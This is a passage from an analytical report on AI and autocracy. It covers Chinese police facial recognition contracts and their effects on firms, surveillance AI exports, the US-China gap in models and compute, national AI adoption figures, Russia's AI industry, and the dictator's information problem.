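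The economists compared politically motivated police contracts with police contracts in places that had been quiet. The political contracts increased firms' commercial software output at least as much, and if anything slightly more. They present this as good news for the regime, because it means that repression does not distract firms from their commercial work. But it also means that police contracts helped firms about as much whatever the motive. Unrest led the police to buy more, but a democracy that bought as much facial recognition to catch burglars might get a similar result.

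The gains to contract winners might also have come at the expense of other firms. The economists found no sign of this among facial recognition firms without contracts. Those based in places with unrest released more software afterwards, though that estimate is imprecise. The economists could not see whether the contracts drew engineers and money away from other kinds of AI or from other industries. If so, facial recognition may have advanced faster without speeding up China's AI industry as a whole.

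### What the police video was worth

Police contracts bring AI firms money, reputation and connections, and can also bring them data. A facial recognition system learns from many images of the same faces at different angles, and few private companies have a camera network comparable to a city's. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tries to measure how much the data alone contributed. It quotes the founder of a leading Chinese AI firm, who said in 2019 that the government was the biggest source of data for companies like his.

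Their argument depends on the fact that a firm can use data more than once. It can train an algorithm on police video and then use the same algorithm in a product that tracks shoppers in a store. In a simplified version of their model, commercial software q depends on government data d, on skills and tools s that serve every product, and on engineers and equipment n that can serve only one product at a time. If the firm gets a little more data, its commercial software changes by

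Δq/Δd = (effect of d) + (effect of s) × Δs/Δd + (effect of n) × Δn/Δd

The first term is positive because the data is useful in itself. The second is usually positive, since handling a lot of data teaches the firm how to manage it. The third is negative if the police contract takes engineers away from commercial work. In theory the total could be positive or negative, so the economists had to measure it.

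They classed a police contract as data-rich if the prefecture had an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per head when it signed, and as data-scarce otherwise. They then used triple differences again, this time to compare how firms' output changed after each type of contract. Because every firm in the comparison had won a police contract, the benefits that all such contracts bring cancel out. Over three years, a data-rich contract led to 1.9 more commercial products than a data-scarce one, an increase of 20.2 per cent, and to 2.9 more government products.

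By the same estimates, however, firms with data-scarce contracts also released about 5.8 more commercial products over those three years. The extra data therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the 7.7-product increase at firms with data-rich contracts. Data's full share may be larger, because data-scarce contracts also provide some video. Still, much of the benefit could have come from having a large customer.

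Data-rich contracts went to firms that were older, were better funded and had produced more software. The economists allowed for lasting differences between firms and found no difference in growth before the contract. The results changed little when they allowed for the value of the contract and the wealth of the prefecture, left out Beijing and Shanghai, or counted only contracts outside a firm's home province. In a further test, they looked only at firms whose parent company had already won a contract through another subsidiary. Customers would learn little about the quality of such firms from a new contract, so the effect should have disappeared if contracts helped mainly by impressing customers, but it didn't. Firms also bid lower for data-rich contracts, and more firms competed for them, as one would expect if they valued the data.

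In *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, Bombardini (2021) raised two main doubts about an earlier version of the study, one of which was its use of cameras per head. In her hypothetical example, Harbin has 100,000 cameras for 10.6 million people and Daqing has 50,000 for 2.9 million. The measure makes Daqing the richer source of data, although Harbin's cameras record far more faces. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman reply in the published paper that training works better when cameras record the same faces repeatedly, which a dense network makes more likely. They also report similar results with a simple count of cameras.

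Her other doubt is that police forces that use cameras heavily may be better at choosing firms that are about to grow. This is harder to answer, because a good judge picks firms before their growth shows, so similar growth before the contract doesn't rule it out. She also noticed that commercial software increased at almost the same time as government software. Firms could have reused their algorithms at once, but some could also have registered the same product for two kinds of customer. The increase remained when the economists counted only major releases, so repackaging is less likely to be the full explanation.

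### Selling to other governments

If police purchases made China's firms more competitive, those firms should sell more abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 surveillance AI deals from 2008 to 2021, collected mostly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. In large urban surveillance systems, known as smart city projects, China had 158 deals and Germany had 124.

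China and the United States sell surveillance AI to different kinds of countries. Among the 100 largest economies, China sold it to 83 and the United States to 57. American exports went mainly to mature democracies, while China's were split almost evenly between mature democracies and countries that are autocracies or weak democracies. Because some countries trade more with China in general, the economists also compared these sales with sales of other advanced technology, such as robots. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than this comparison would predict. The equivalent American figure was close to zero.

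Foreign buyers timed their purchases much as the Chinese police did. Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI for each standard deviation increase in unrest that year. There was no such increase in the years just before or after, for American surveillance AI, or among mature democracies. The statistical support is moderate. The simplest estimate falls short of significance at the 5 per cent level, and the estimates with more controls roughly reach it.

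Beraja and colleagues found that election quality declined in countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. They don't claim that the software caused the decline, and suggest that the purchases and the decline both result from a government's decision to tighten its control. Their figures also show a decline after purchases of American software, though less clearly. Among autocracies and weak democracies, one of the 21 countries with above-median imports during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

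The data also covers only deals that firms chose to publicise, and the economists know the value of only about 5 per cent of them. American firms may be less willing to announce sales to dictators, although the results were similar when the economists excluded the United States. The economists group "weak democracies" with autocracies, so the results apply to more countries than this report defines as autocracies. Mature democracies bought less surveillance AI from China but more overall, about 18 deals each compared with fewer than nine for the other countries.

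In most autocracies, then, the desire to control unrest helps foreign firms. A government with few AI companies at home buys from Huawei or Hikvision, which gives Chinese firms more customers but does little for the buyer's own industry. A country also needs capable firms, engineers and a large budget to turn repression into domestic innovation. China had these, and most other autocracies lack them. Russia is the clearest other candidate. Beraja and colleagues note that Chinese and Russian firms held five of the top ten places in an American government test of facial recognition algorithms, with Chinese firms in the first four.

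### Is more software better software?

Counting new products treats a small tool and a major advance alike. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the products they count are mostly small inventions. They offer several signs that quality rose too. Facial recognition firms with more products have higher market values. Output also rose for video-based recognition, which is technically harder than matching still photographs. The accuracy rankings show that the best Chinese firms were world leaders, but not that police contracts were the reason.

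The economists also claim less than some summaries of their work suggest. They say political repression contributed to China's AI innovation, but they do not believe it is the main source, or that China's political stability comes mainly from AI. According to Dizikes, Beraja does not think the findings contradict the research linking democracy with growth, discussed in the previous section. The findings show one way for an autocracy to grow faster than it otherwise would.

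Even with this help, a firm may do worse than it would in a democracy. Suppose police contracts raised a firm's output by half, while the fear of expropriation and the censorship of information halved it. The firm would end up with 75 per cent of the output it would have had without either, even though studies of the contracts would correctly find a large gain.

### Democracies as customers

Democratic governments also create technology by buying it. Beraja and colleagues cite DARPA, the US Defense Department research agency that funded the precursor to the internet, as well as Israel's military and its technology industry, and France's state-led nuclear programme. In the 1990s DARPA also managed a facial recognition programme called FERET, which collected 14,126 images of 1,199 people so that researchers could train and test their systems on the same faces.

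FERET was tiny compared with the Heilongjiang contract, which had to cover 30 million people. This is partly because computers and cameras improved in the twenty years between them. But the FERET researchers also photographed people specifically for the project, while the Chinese police could use records of people who had no say in it. In a democracy, sharing records this way is open to challenge. In 2017, Britain's data protection regulator ruled that a London hospital trust had broken the law when it gave 1.6 million patients' records to the AI company DeepMind, which was testing an app to detect kidney injury.

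Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) report in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that 13 local British police forces use vans with facial recognition cameras to scan passers-by for wanted people. Britain has a patchwork of recommendations instead of a dedicated law, and independent auditors found that officers have wide discretion over how to use the vans. Courts exercise some control. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The force later resumed using it under revised rules.

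British police purchases have also done little to build a British industry. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police both used software from NEC, a Japanese company that has repeatedly ranked first in US government accuracy tests. NEC's success shows that a firm from a democracy can become a leader in facial recognition without a surveillance state at home.

In the United States, demand is large but scattered. Flock Safety, a private company, supplies cameras that read number plates in more than 6,000 cities, according to Sania and colleagues. Its customers include police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations, and each owns the data its cameras collect. Although these cameras read plates rather than faces, their spread shows that surveillance can grow quickly in a democracy without central direction. Sania and colleagues argue that this fragmentation makes the network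 harder to regulate, since no single authority is responsible for it. For facial recognition, many American police forces have used Clearview AI, which built its database by copying billions of photographs from websites and social media, so it did not need the state to supply faces.

Some American cities and companies have restricted facial recognition. San Francisco banned its agencies from using it in 2019. Beraja and colleagues found that three of the 23 American companies in their data had restricted sales: IBM by type of regime, Microsoft to police departments, and Google to governments in general. A Chinese company that refused to sell to the police would take a serious risk, and a Chinese city could hardly ban the police's cameras.

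*From Democracies to Autocracies* does not measure innovation, so it can't show whether Flock's or the British police's contracts sped up any firm. But the comparison suggests that any capable state can probably help firms by buying from them, and can help them more if it has useful data to share. Autocracies can probably collect and share more personal data because their citizens can't easily object. China had thousands of firms competing to use that data because of its size and its technology industry.

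### Since 2020

The contract records end in 2019 and the unrest records in 2020, and the firms' fortunes have changed considerably since. Their work for the police had already begun to hurt them in October 2019, when the United States put Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu on a trade blacklist for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. The blacklist limited their access to American technology. In December 2021 the United States also barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, days before the company was due to list its shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the listing and completed it later that month. Megvii and Yitu abandoned plans to list in Shanghai, though a smaller competitor, CloudWalk, listed there in 2022.

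China's local governments also turned out to be unreliable customers. They ran short of money after the pandemic and the collapse of the property boom, so they cut orders and delayed payments. SenseTime's business with cities brought in nearly half of its revenue in 2021 and less than a tenth in 2023. By 2024 it earned more than 60 per cent of its revenue from generative AI, which produces text and images, but was still making large losses. The two years of extra software that Beraja and colleagues measured are real, but a longer study might find that some of the gain faded or that firms had become too dependent on one customer.

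SenseTime's change of direction also tests whether the mechanism works for language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Facial recognition suited the Chinese state unusually well because the police had the best data and the product was useful for both policing and shops. Language models learn mainly from text and code, most of which comes from the internet and books. They learn little about writing or programming from street video, so the data that gave China's facial recognition firms their advantage is much less useful for building them.

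Compute is the scarce input, and unlike data, it can't be used for two jobs at once. In the model from *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, a firm can use the same police video for its government and commercial products, so serving the state need not slow down its other work. But if a firm has 1,000 chips and a police contract occupies 200 of them, only 800 are left to train its next commercial model. The third term in the equation, which was small enough in facial recognition for the gains to outweigh it, becomes much more important. The state could make up for this by paying for more chips, but export controls limit how many of the best ones a Chinese firm can buy. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

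The facial recognition boom did leave skilled people and data centres that language model developers could use. SenseTime opened a large data centre in Shanghai in 2022 and now uses its computing power for language models. Yan Junjie, a former vice-president of SenseTime, founded MiniMax, one of China's better-known language model companies. Skilled people and data centres correspond to the s and n in the model and, unlike police video, can be used in other branches of AI. But any large technology company produces them, and American laboratories got theirs from Google and other firms whose main customers were advertisers.

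## Which countries are building and adopting AI fastest?

In late 2026 the United States has the best AI models and the most compute, China is adding the most electricity, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Singapore have the largest shares of people using AI. V-Dem classifies China, the UAE and Singapore as autocracies, but they have little else in common, and most autocracies rank far below them.

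### How far behind are China's best models?

Estimates from late 2026 put China's best AI models about three to nine months behind those of the United States. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the shortest gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Using scores on standard tests from the firm Artificial Analysis, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, about three months behind the best publicly available models. Looking only at cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Dan Wang estimated a gap of six to nine months in his Freedom Frequency essay. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the gap may reach nine months.

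The choice of test accounts for some of this spread. Two models with similar scores on short questions can be far apart on a long task such as breaking into a computer system, which takes many correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 36 per cent for a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. Chinese laboratories may also have raised their general scores through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

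The comparisons also depend on which models they include. Raschka and Epoch AI both studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic, an American laboratory, observes in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that Chinese firms seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, in which case the true gap is shorter than these comparisons suggest. American laboratories also hold models back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, so a comparison of public models leaves out that part of the American lead.

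Some analysts report the gap as a percentage. According to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall in performance at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-owned newspaper, gave about 3 per cent in October. To turn a gap in scores into months, one needs to know how fast the best score is rising:

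lag in months ≈ gap in scores ÷ monthly rise in the best score

A 6-point gap in scores is a lag of three months if the best score rises by 2 points a month, and six months if it rises by 1. When the best models get close to full marks, scores bunch together even if the weaker models are just as many months behind. So estimates of a 3 per cent gap in scores and a lag of several months can both be right. The gap also depends on the date, since it shrinks after every big Chinese release and grows after every big American one.

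China's strength is also spread across more laboratories. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American frontier labs with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. That group may be shrinking. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, write that exhibitors at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai showed more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer in 2026. They add that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, and that investors expect the state to support it.

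China, an autocracy, is a close second to the United States at the frontier and ahead of every other democracy. It leads in open-weight models, since Raschka estimates that the best American one is about six months behind the leading closed models, twice the lag of China's Kimi. But no other autocracy is near the frontier, and neither are most democracies, so the gap between the two countries is weak evidence about the effect of regime type.

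### Why China has less compute

Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. The gap in chip production is even wider. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and wants tighter export controls, cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces 4 per cent as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The ratios differ because Wang's covers all the compute each country has, while Huawei's covers one year's output from two companies. Nvidia sells to the whole world, and Chinese firms own many of its chips, some of them smuggled.

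American export controls are the main cause. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and its allies have restricted sales of the machines that make them. The most important of these use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine patterns on silicon, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Chinese contacts told Graylin that a usable domestic version was about five years away. Anthropic says China also cannot yet mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

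Practitioners at the Shanghai conference described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the best. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, which they use through partners abroad. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them, and its newest system links 8,192. This helps with training but does much less to reduce the cost of each answer a finished model gives.

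The other cause is Beijing's own policy. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The policy brings Huawei more customers and gives it a reason to improve, but engineers lose time adapting their models to domestic chips, according to Graylin. Democracies make similar trade-offs. In 2020 Britain ordered phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027, and the minister responsible accepted that this would delay the 5G rollout by two to three years.

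The United States has treated China as a rival rather than punishing autocracies in general. In November 2025 it approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to a company in the UAE and one in Saudi Arabia, both closed autocracies. So China's shortage of compute is due more to its rivalry with the United States than to its regime, although the regime is one reason for the rivalry.

### Electricity and data centres

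China is far ahead in building electricity generation. Wang reports that it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. China has 39 nuclear power plants under construction, and the United States has none. Much of the new capacity in both countries is wind and solar, which generate far less over a year than they would at full output, so these totals overstate the electricity added.

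The United States has enough power in total for AI, but not in the right places. American power projects typically wait years for permission to connect to the grid, and data centres compete with homes and factories for electricity. China has plentiful power but too few good chips. Cheap electricity makes up for part of the chip shortage because it lets Chinese firms run less efficient chips affordably.

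Other autocracies do not necessarily build quickly. Russia has plenty of gas, but its generating capacity has grown only slowly. The UAE better supports the claim that autocracies move faster. In 2025 it announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The ruling family controls the land, the utilities and the main AI company, so nobody in the country can realistically block the project. The US government can, because the campus needs American chips. A democracy can also build fast when it lets a company do so. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built a large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, using gas turbines whose permits local residents later disputed.

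### Where people use AI most

The widest comparison of AI use comes from Microsoft, which covers 147 economies. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the method. They take records from Windows computers whose owners agree to share them, and work out how many users visit services such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. They then scale the result up to everyone aged 15 to 64:

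AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

If half of a country's Microsoft users use AI, 60 per cent of its people have a computer, and the adjustment for phones is 1.2, the estimate is 36 per cent. The published method also corrects for people who use AI on both a phone and a computer.

The latest figures cover the second quarter of 2026. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026), in a report on Microsoft's new figures, gives 73.3 per cent for the UAE, 64.3 per cent for Singapore and 18.8 per cent for the world. The American figure was 33.0 per cent, which kept the United States in 21st place, as the Chinese portal Phoenix (2026) noted in its own report. The full table in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) covers the previous quarter:

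| Country | Regime (V-Dem) | People aged 15 to 64 using AI, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Autocracy | 70.1% |
| Singapore | Autocracy | 63.4% |
| Norway | Democracy | 48.6% |
| France | Democracy | 47.8% |
| Qatar | Autocracy | 41.8% |
| South Korea | Democracy | 37.1% |
| Taiwan | Democracy | 31.8% |
| United States | Democracy | 31.3% |
| Saudi Arabia | Autocracy | 29.4% |
| Vietnam | Autocracy | 26.5% |
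| Japan | Democracy | 22.5% |
| India | Autocracy | 17.6% |
| China | Autocracy | 16.4% |
| Russia | Autocracy | 9.5% |

China is about 69th in this table and Russia about 117th, but both positions are doubtful. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

Surveys by Chinese authorities find much higher use than Microsoft does. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population. Microsoft estimated that 15.4 per cent of people in China aged 15 to 64, or about 150 million, used it in the first half of that year. The Chinese figure is higher partly because it includes people outside that age range and people who use AI only on their phones. Surveys in the United States also give higher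 figures than Microsoft's. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 54.6 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, about twice Microsoft's estimate. So China probably ranks well above 69th, but the surveys still put it behind the United States.

### Income or regime?

Misra and colleagues found that countries with higher income per head tend to use AI more. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.83, where 1 would mean that countries ranked in the same order on both. Squaring the correlation suggests that a country's income rank accounts for about two thirds of the variation in its AI-use rank.

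Income matters largely because AI use depends on electricity, internet access and digital skills, which are more common in richer countries. According to Microsoft, 98 per cent of people in richer countries as a group have electricity, 90 per cent use the internet and 70 per cent have basic digital skills, compared with 89, 66 and 48 per cent in poorer countries. Many people in poorer countries who have internet access do use AI. Misra and colleagues estimate that 12 per cent of working-age people in Zambia used it, compared with 34 per cent of those with internet access.

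AI use in the UAE and Singapore is well above what their incomes predict, while in the United States and Denmark it is below. Misra and colleagues did not set out to test whether regime type explains these differences, and no published study appears to have tested whether regime type predicts AI use among countries with similar incomes.

In a rough comparison using the Microsoft table, the median share of users is about 36 per cent in six rich autocracies (the UAE, Singapore, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Oman and Kuwait) and about 38 per cent in 22 of the richest democracies, from Norway to Japan. The autocracies range from 21 to 70 per cent and the democracies from 23 to 49. Economic growth follows the same pattern, with autocracies doing no better on average but varying more. Six countries are far too few to establish anything, but the figures show no sign of a general advantage for autocracies.

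The UAE's lead probably has several causes. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) credits early planning. In 2017 the UAE appointed a minister for AI and published a strategy for nine sectors, and it later offered special visas to skilled workers and set up places where firms could test products under lighter rules. A democracy could adopt all of these policies. The UAE's population probably also helps, since nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, most of whom came to work, and many use English, the language that AI models handled best at first.

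Growth rates seem to favour autocracies. In Microsoft's list of the 15 countries where AI use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, at least 11 are autocracies, including Iran, Laos, Belarus and Vietnam. But these are percentage increases, which are easier to achieve from a low base. Cambodia made the list with growth of 24.8 per cent, which raised the share of people using AI from 4.6 to 5.7 per cent. South Korea, a democracy, gained the most percentage points in the first quarter of 2026 (6.4), just ahead of the UAE (6.1). Microsoft attributes South Korea's surge to government policy, models that had become much better at Korean, and a craze for AI images in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli.

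### Use by firms and the diffusion deficit

Chatting with an AI model is easier than rebuilding a business around one, so countries that lead in personal use may not lead in business use. Singapore's government found that only 14.5 per cent of small and medium-sized firms used AI in 2024, compared with 13.5 per cent of European Union firms with at least ten employees. Yet in Microsoft's data, personal use is far higher in Singapore than in almost every European country. Denmark, by contrast, ranks only 22nd in Microsoft's table, but 42 per cent of its firms used AI in 2025, the highest share in the European Union, according to the EU's statistics office. In Romania the share was 5 per cent, though both countries are democracies under the same European AI law.

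Chinese and American firms are harder to compare. The Stanford AI Index for 2025 reproduces a McKinsey survey in which 75 per cent of organisations in Greater China and 82 per cent in North America reported using AI in at least one part of their business. Such surveys mostly reach managers at large companies, and a company can answer yes after one small trial. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, points to China's strength in factories and robots. China has a large supply of hardware in this area, and more than 200 robotics firms exhibited in Shanghai. However, Graylin thinks that software and training are holding these firms back and that shipments are a poor measure of progress.

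Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks people overrate China because they look at what it invents and overlook how slowly inventions spread there, which he calls China's diffusion deficit. He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use, make a country richer and stronger only after thousands of firms have bought them, trained people and reorganised their work. This has usually taken decades, so a country's ability to invent is a poor guide to how much it will gain.

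Ding's best-known evidence concerns cloud computing, which lets firms rent computing power and software over the internet. China has giants such as Alibaba Cloud, but *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a piece in his newsletter ChinAI, puts the share of Chinese businesses using the cloud at half the American rate. This matters for AI because most firms use models through the cloud. A factory that keeps its records on paper or on one old computer has little to connect a model to.

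In his research on the deficit, Ding compares China with the Soviet Union after the Second World War, which had the same trouble spreading its inventions. Although both countries were autocracies, he explains differences between countries mainly by skills, above all by how many ordinary engineers a country trains and how well its universities work with its industries. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) gives the example of Japan, a democracy that led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not spread computers through its economy as well as the United States did.

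The cloud figure is only indirect evidence about AI, because firms can skip a stage, as many Chinese shoppers did when they went from cash to phone payments without ever owning a credit card. AI may also spread faster than earlier technologies because it can do some of the adapting itself. The clearest example is software. On the code-sharing site GitHub, the monthly number of accepted changes linked to AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026, according to Microsoft. Ding replies that reorganising still takes time. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, but for a while spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. Firms across the economy would have to learn the same lessons. His view looks stronger for hospitals and factories than for software.

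### China's AI Plus plan

The Chinese government has drawn much the same conclusion as Ding, that use matters more than invention. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI Plus plan, which aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030 in six areas, including science, industry, consumption and public services. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this focus on goals other than the frontier to both Beijing's policy and the constraints on the industry. China is short of chips for training the best models, so it has good reason to concentrate on using adequate ones.

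Progress towards the targets is hard to measure because the plan doesn't define penetration. It could mean the share of people who have used a chatbot, the share of new phones with AI features or the share of firms using an AI agent. If it means people, the official count of 36.5 per cent in mid-2025 was about halfway to the 2027 target, while Microsoft's figure of 16.4 per cent in early 2026 would be less than a quarter of the way. If it means new phones, China could reach the target because manufacturers put AI in every phone they sell.

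Spending on AI in China is also consistent with many people trying it but few businesses depending on it. Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories earn little at home from text models and general assistants, although customers do pay for video generation, and that foreign demand now drives their growth. Fierce price competition and free models explain some of the low domestic revenue, so it need not mean low use.

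The plan does have advantages. Wang thinks China coordinates its efforts to bring AI into the economy better than the United States does, and he cites a Stanford survey in which 84 per cent of Chinese people were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. The state can also give companies access to data. One firm at the Shanghai conference described free access to the records of about 300 million patients a year, which no company in the United States or the European Union could get. As with the police video, this advantage depends partly on the regime.

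Campaigns in China work through local officials, who provide AI firms with offices, some compute and access to city leaders. According to Graylin, their superiors judge them on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability, but not on the use of AI. Officials who have to protect jobs have good reason to attract AI companies but little reason to press local factories to replace their workers. Officials may also exaggerate their achievements, so the most reliable measures of AI Plus are likely to come from outside the government.

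### Russia

Russia's leaders understood the importance of AI early. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and in 2019 his government adopted a national AI strategy. Russia also had strong mathematicians, a successful search company in Yandex and, as the previous section showed, some of the best facial recognition firms. But its chatbots, YandexGPT and GigaChat (from the state-controlled bank Sberbank), have few users abroad.

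Much of the damage to Russia's AI industry came from the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Western governments cut off Russia's supply of advanced chips, and the country's digital minister said about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left that year. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold its Russian business in 2024. Arkady Volozh, a Yandex founder who had condemned the war, now runs Nebius, the part of the company that stayed abroad, which builds data centres for customers including Microsoft.

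Microsoft estimates that 9.5 per cent of working-age Russians used AI in early 2026. The estimate is probably too low, since Microsoft sees little of what Russians do online, but it would have to nearly double to match the 17.5 per cent in Romania, a democracy that has been poorer than Russia in most years since 2000. Kazakhstan, an autocracy with a similar income per head and many Russian speakers, is at 15.9 per cent. Russia also relies heavily on a Chinese model, DeepSeek, which had 43 per cent of the Russian market in 2025. The war in Ukraine explains much of Russia's position, and the regime helps to explain the war, because no parliament or court could stop Putin from starting it.

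## What is the dictator's information problem, and does AI inherit it?

When Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine, he seems to have misjudged both Ukrainian morale and the strength of his own army. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, treat the invasion as a case of the dictator's information problem, in which repression and fear make citizens and officials hide the truth, so the ruler bases decisions on distorted reports. The problem also affects rulers who use AI for control, because many AI systems learn from what these citizens and officials write.

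### Why frightened people look loyal

The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave the best-known account of the problem in 1998. The more a ruler threatens people, the less they dare say anything that might displease him, and the less he knows what they think. Wintrobe concluded that the more powerful a dictator becomes, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid". He called this the dictator's dilemma.

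Another economist, Timur Kuran, called the behaviour behind it preference falsification, which means publicly supporting something one privately opposes. It can hide a coming revolution until the day it starts. Suppose ten people all want the ruler gone, but each will protest only if enough others are already protesting. Two of them need one other protester, and the other eight need two, three, four and so on up to nine. Nobody moves, and all ten look loyal to anyone who reads their posts. Then a price rise makes one of the first two angry enough to protest alone. The other joins, which is enough for the person who needed two, and soon all ten are in the street, though hardly anyone's opinion of the ruler has changed.

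Something like this happened to Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's Communist dictator. In 1968 tens of thousands of people cheered him in Bucharest's Palace Square when he denounced the invasion of Czechoslovakia. In December 1989 he spoke there again, to a crowd that Party officials had assembled. The crowd jeered, and within four days he and his wife were dead.

Officials falsify information too. Farrell and colleagues describe how Chinese local officials could win promotion through rapid economic growth, and often manipulated the statistics to show it. During Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved villagers into city apartments to improve the figures, and the villagers later fell back into poverty. Officials in democracies also distort statistics. In 2014, Britain's statistics regulator withdrew its quality mark from police crime figures because forces were failing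 to record many crimes. But the regulator was independent of the police and could report the problem publicly.

### When does the dilemma exist?

Wintrobe's conclusion does not follow automatically, because the secret police who frighten people into silence also break up protests. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares the two effects with a mathematical model. In the model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether he is popular, but both see a public signal, such as what people say in polls or on the street. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise the security forces, and the opposition decides whether to challenge him. He falls only if he is unpopular, has not mobilised and faces a challenge.

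Let p be the chance, before anyone sees the signal, that the ruler is popular. A popular ruler always receives public praise. An unpopular ruler receives it with probability q, which rises with repression because more people falsify their preferences. After hearing praise, both sides should put the chance that he is popular at

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Take p = 0.4, and suppose the opposition challenges whenever it thinks the ruler is more than 40 per cent likely to be unpopular. Power is worth 1 to the ruler. Mobilising keeps him in power but costs him something, and it costs less in a more repressive state, whose forces are already on the payroll. These illustrative numbers give three outcomes when the public praises him:

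| Repression | q | Chance he is popular, given praise | Value to him of mobilising | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 69% | 0.2 | The opposition believes the praise and stays at home |
| Medium | 0.6 | 53% | 0.4 | He gambles on being popular, the opposition challenges, and he falls 47% of the time |
| High | 0.9 | 43% | 0.8 | He mobilises, whether or not there is a threat |

With low repression there is no dilemma. With high repression the ruler knows least, but he is safe because he always pays for protection. He is in danger at moderate levels of repression, where praise is believable enough to tempt him not to pay but too doubtful to deter the opposition. So repression makes rulers ignorant, as Wintrobe said, but it makes them less secure only at moderate levels.

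Elections that the ruler manipulates but can still lose make his position easier. In the middle case, his best plan is to win whenever he is popular and rig the result to win about 74 per cent of the time when he isn't. A victory then raises the opposition's belief in his popularity from 53 to 60 per cent, just enough to keep it at home, and his chance of survival rises from 53 to 88 per cent. He still risks losing power, as Poland's Wojciech Jaruzelski and Chile's Augusto Pinochet did after losing votes they had allowed. Gehlbach and colleagues also find that when a repressive apparatus is neither very easy nor very hard to build, such elections can lead a ruler to choose more repression, because he needs less information from other sources.

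This is a theory of autocracy in general, presented without a test on data. The model does not include AI, but AI could change two of its numbers. Software that read the public mood more accurately would lower q. Software that made it easier to stop protests would raise the value of mobilising, and would protect a ruler even if he still had no idea what people thought. The finding that police AI reduced unrest in Chinese prefectures fits the second possibility better.

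### How China's rulers find out anyway

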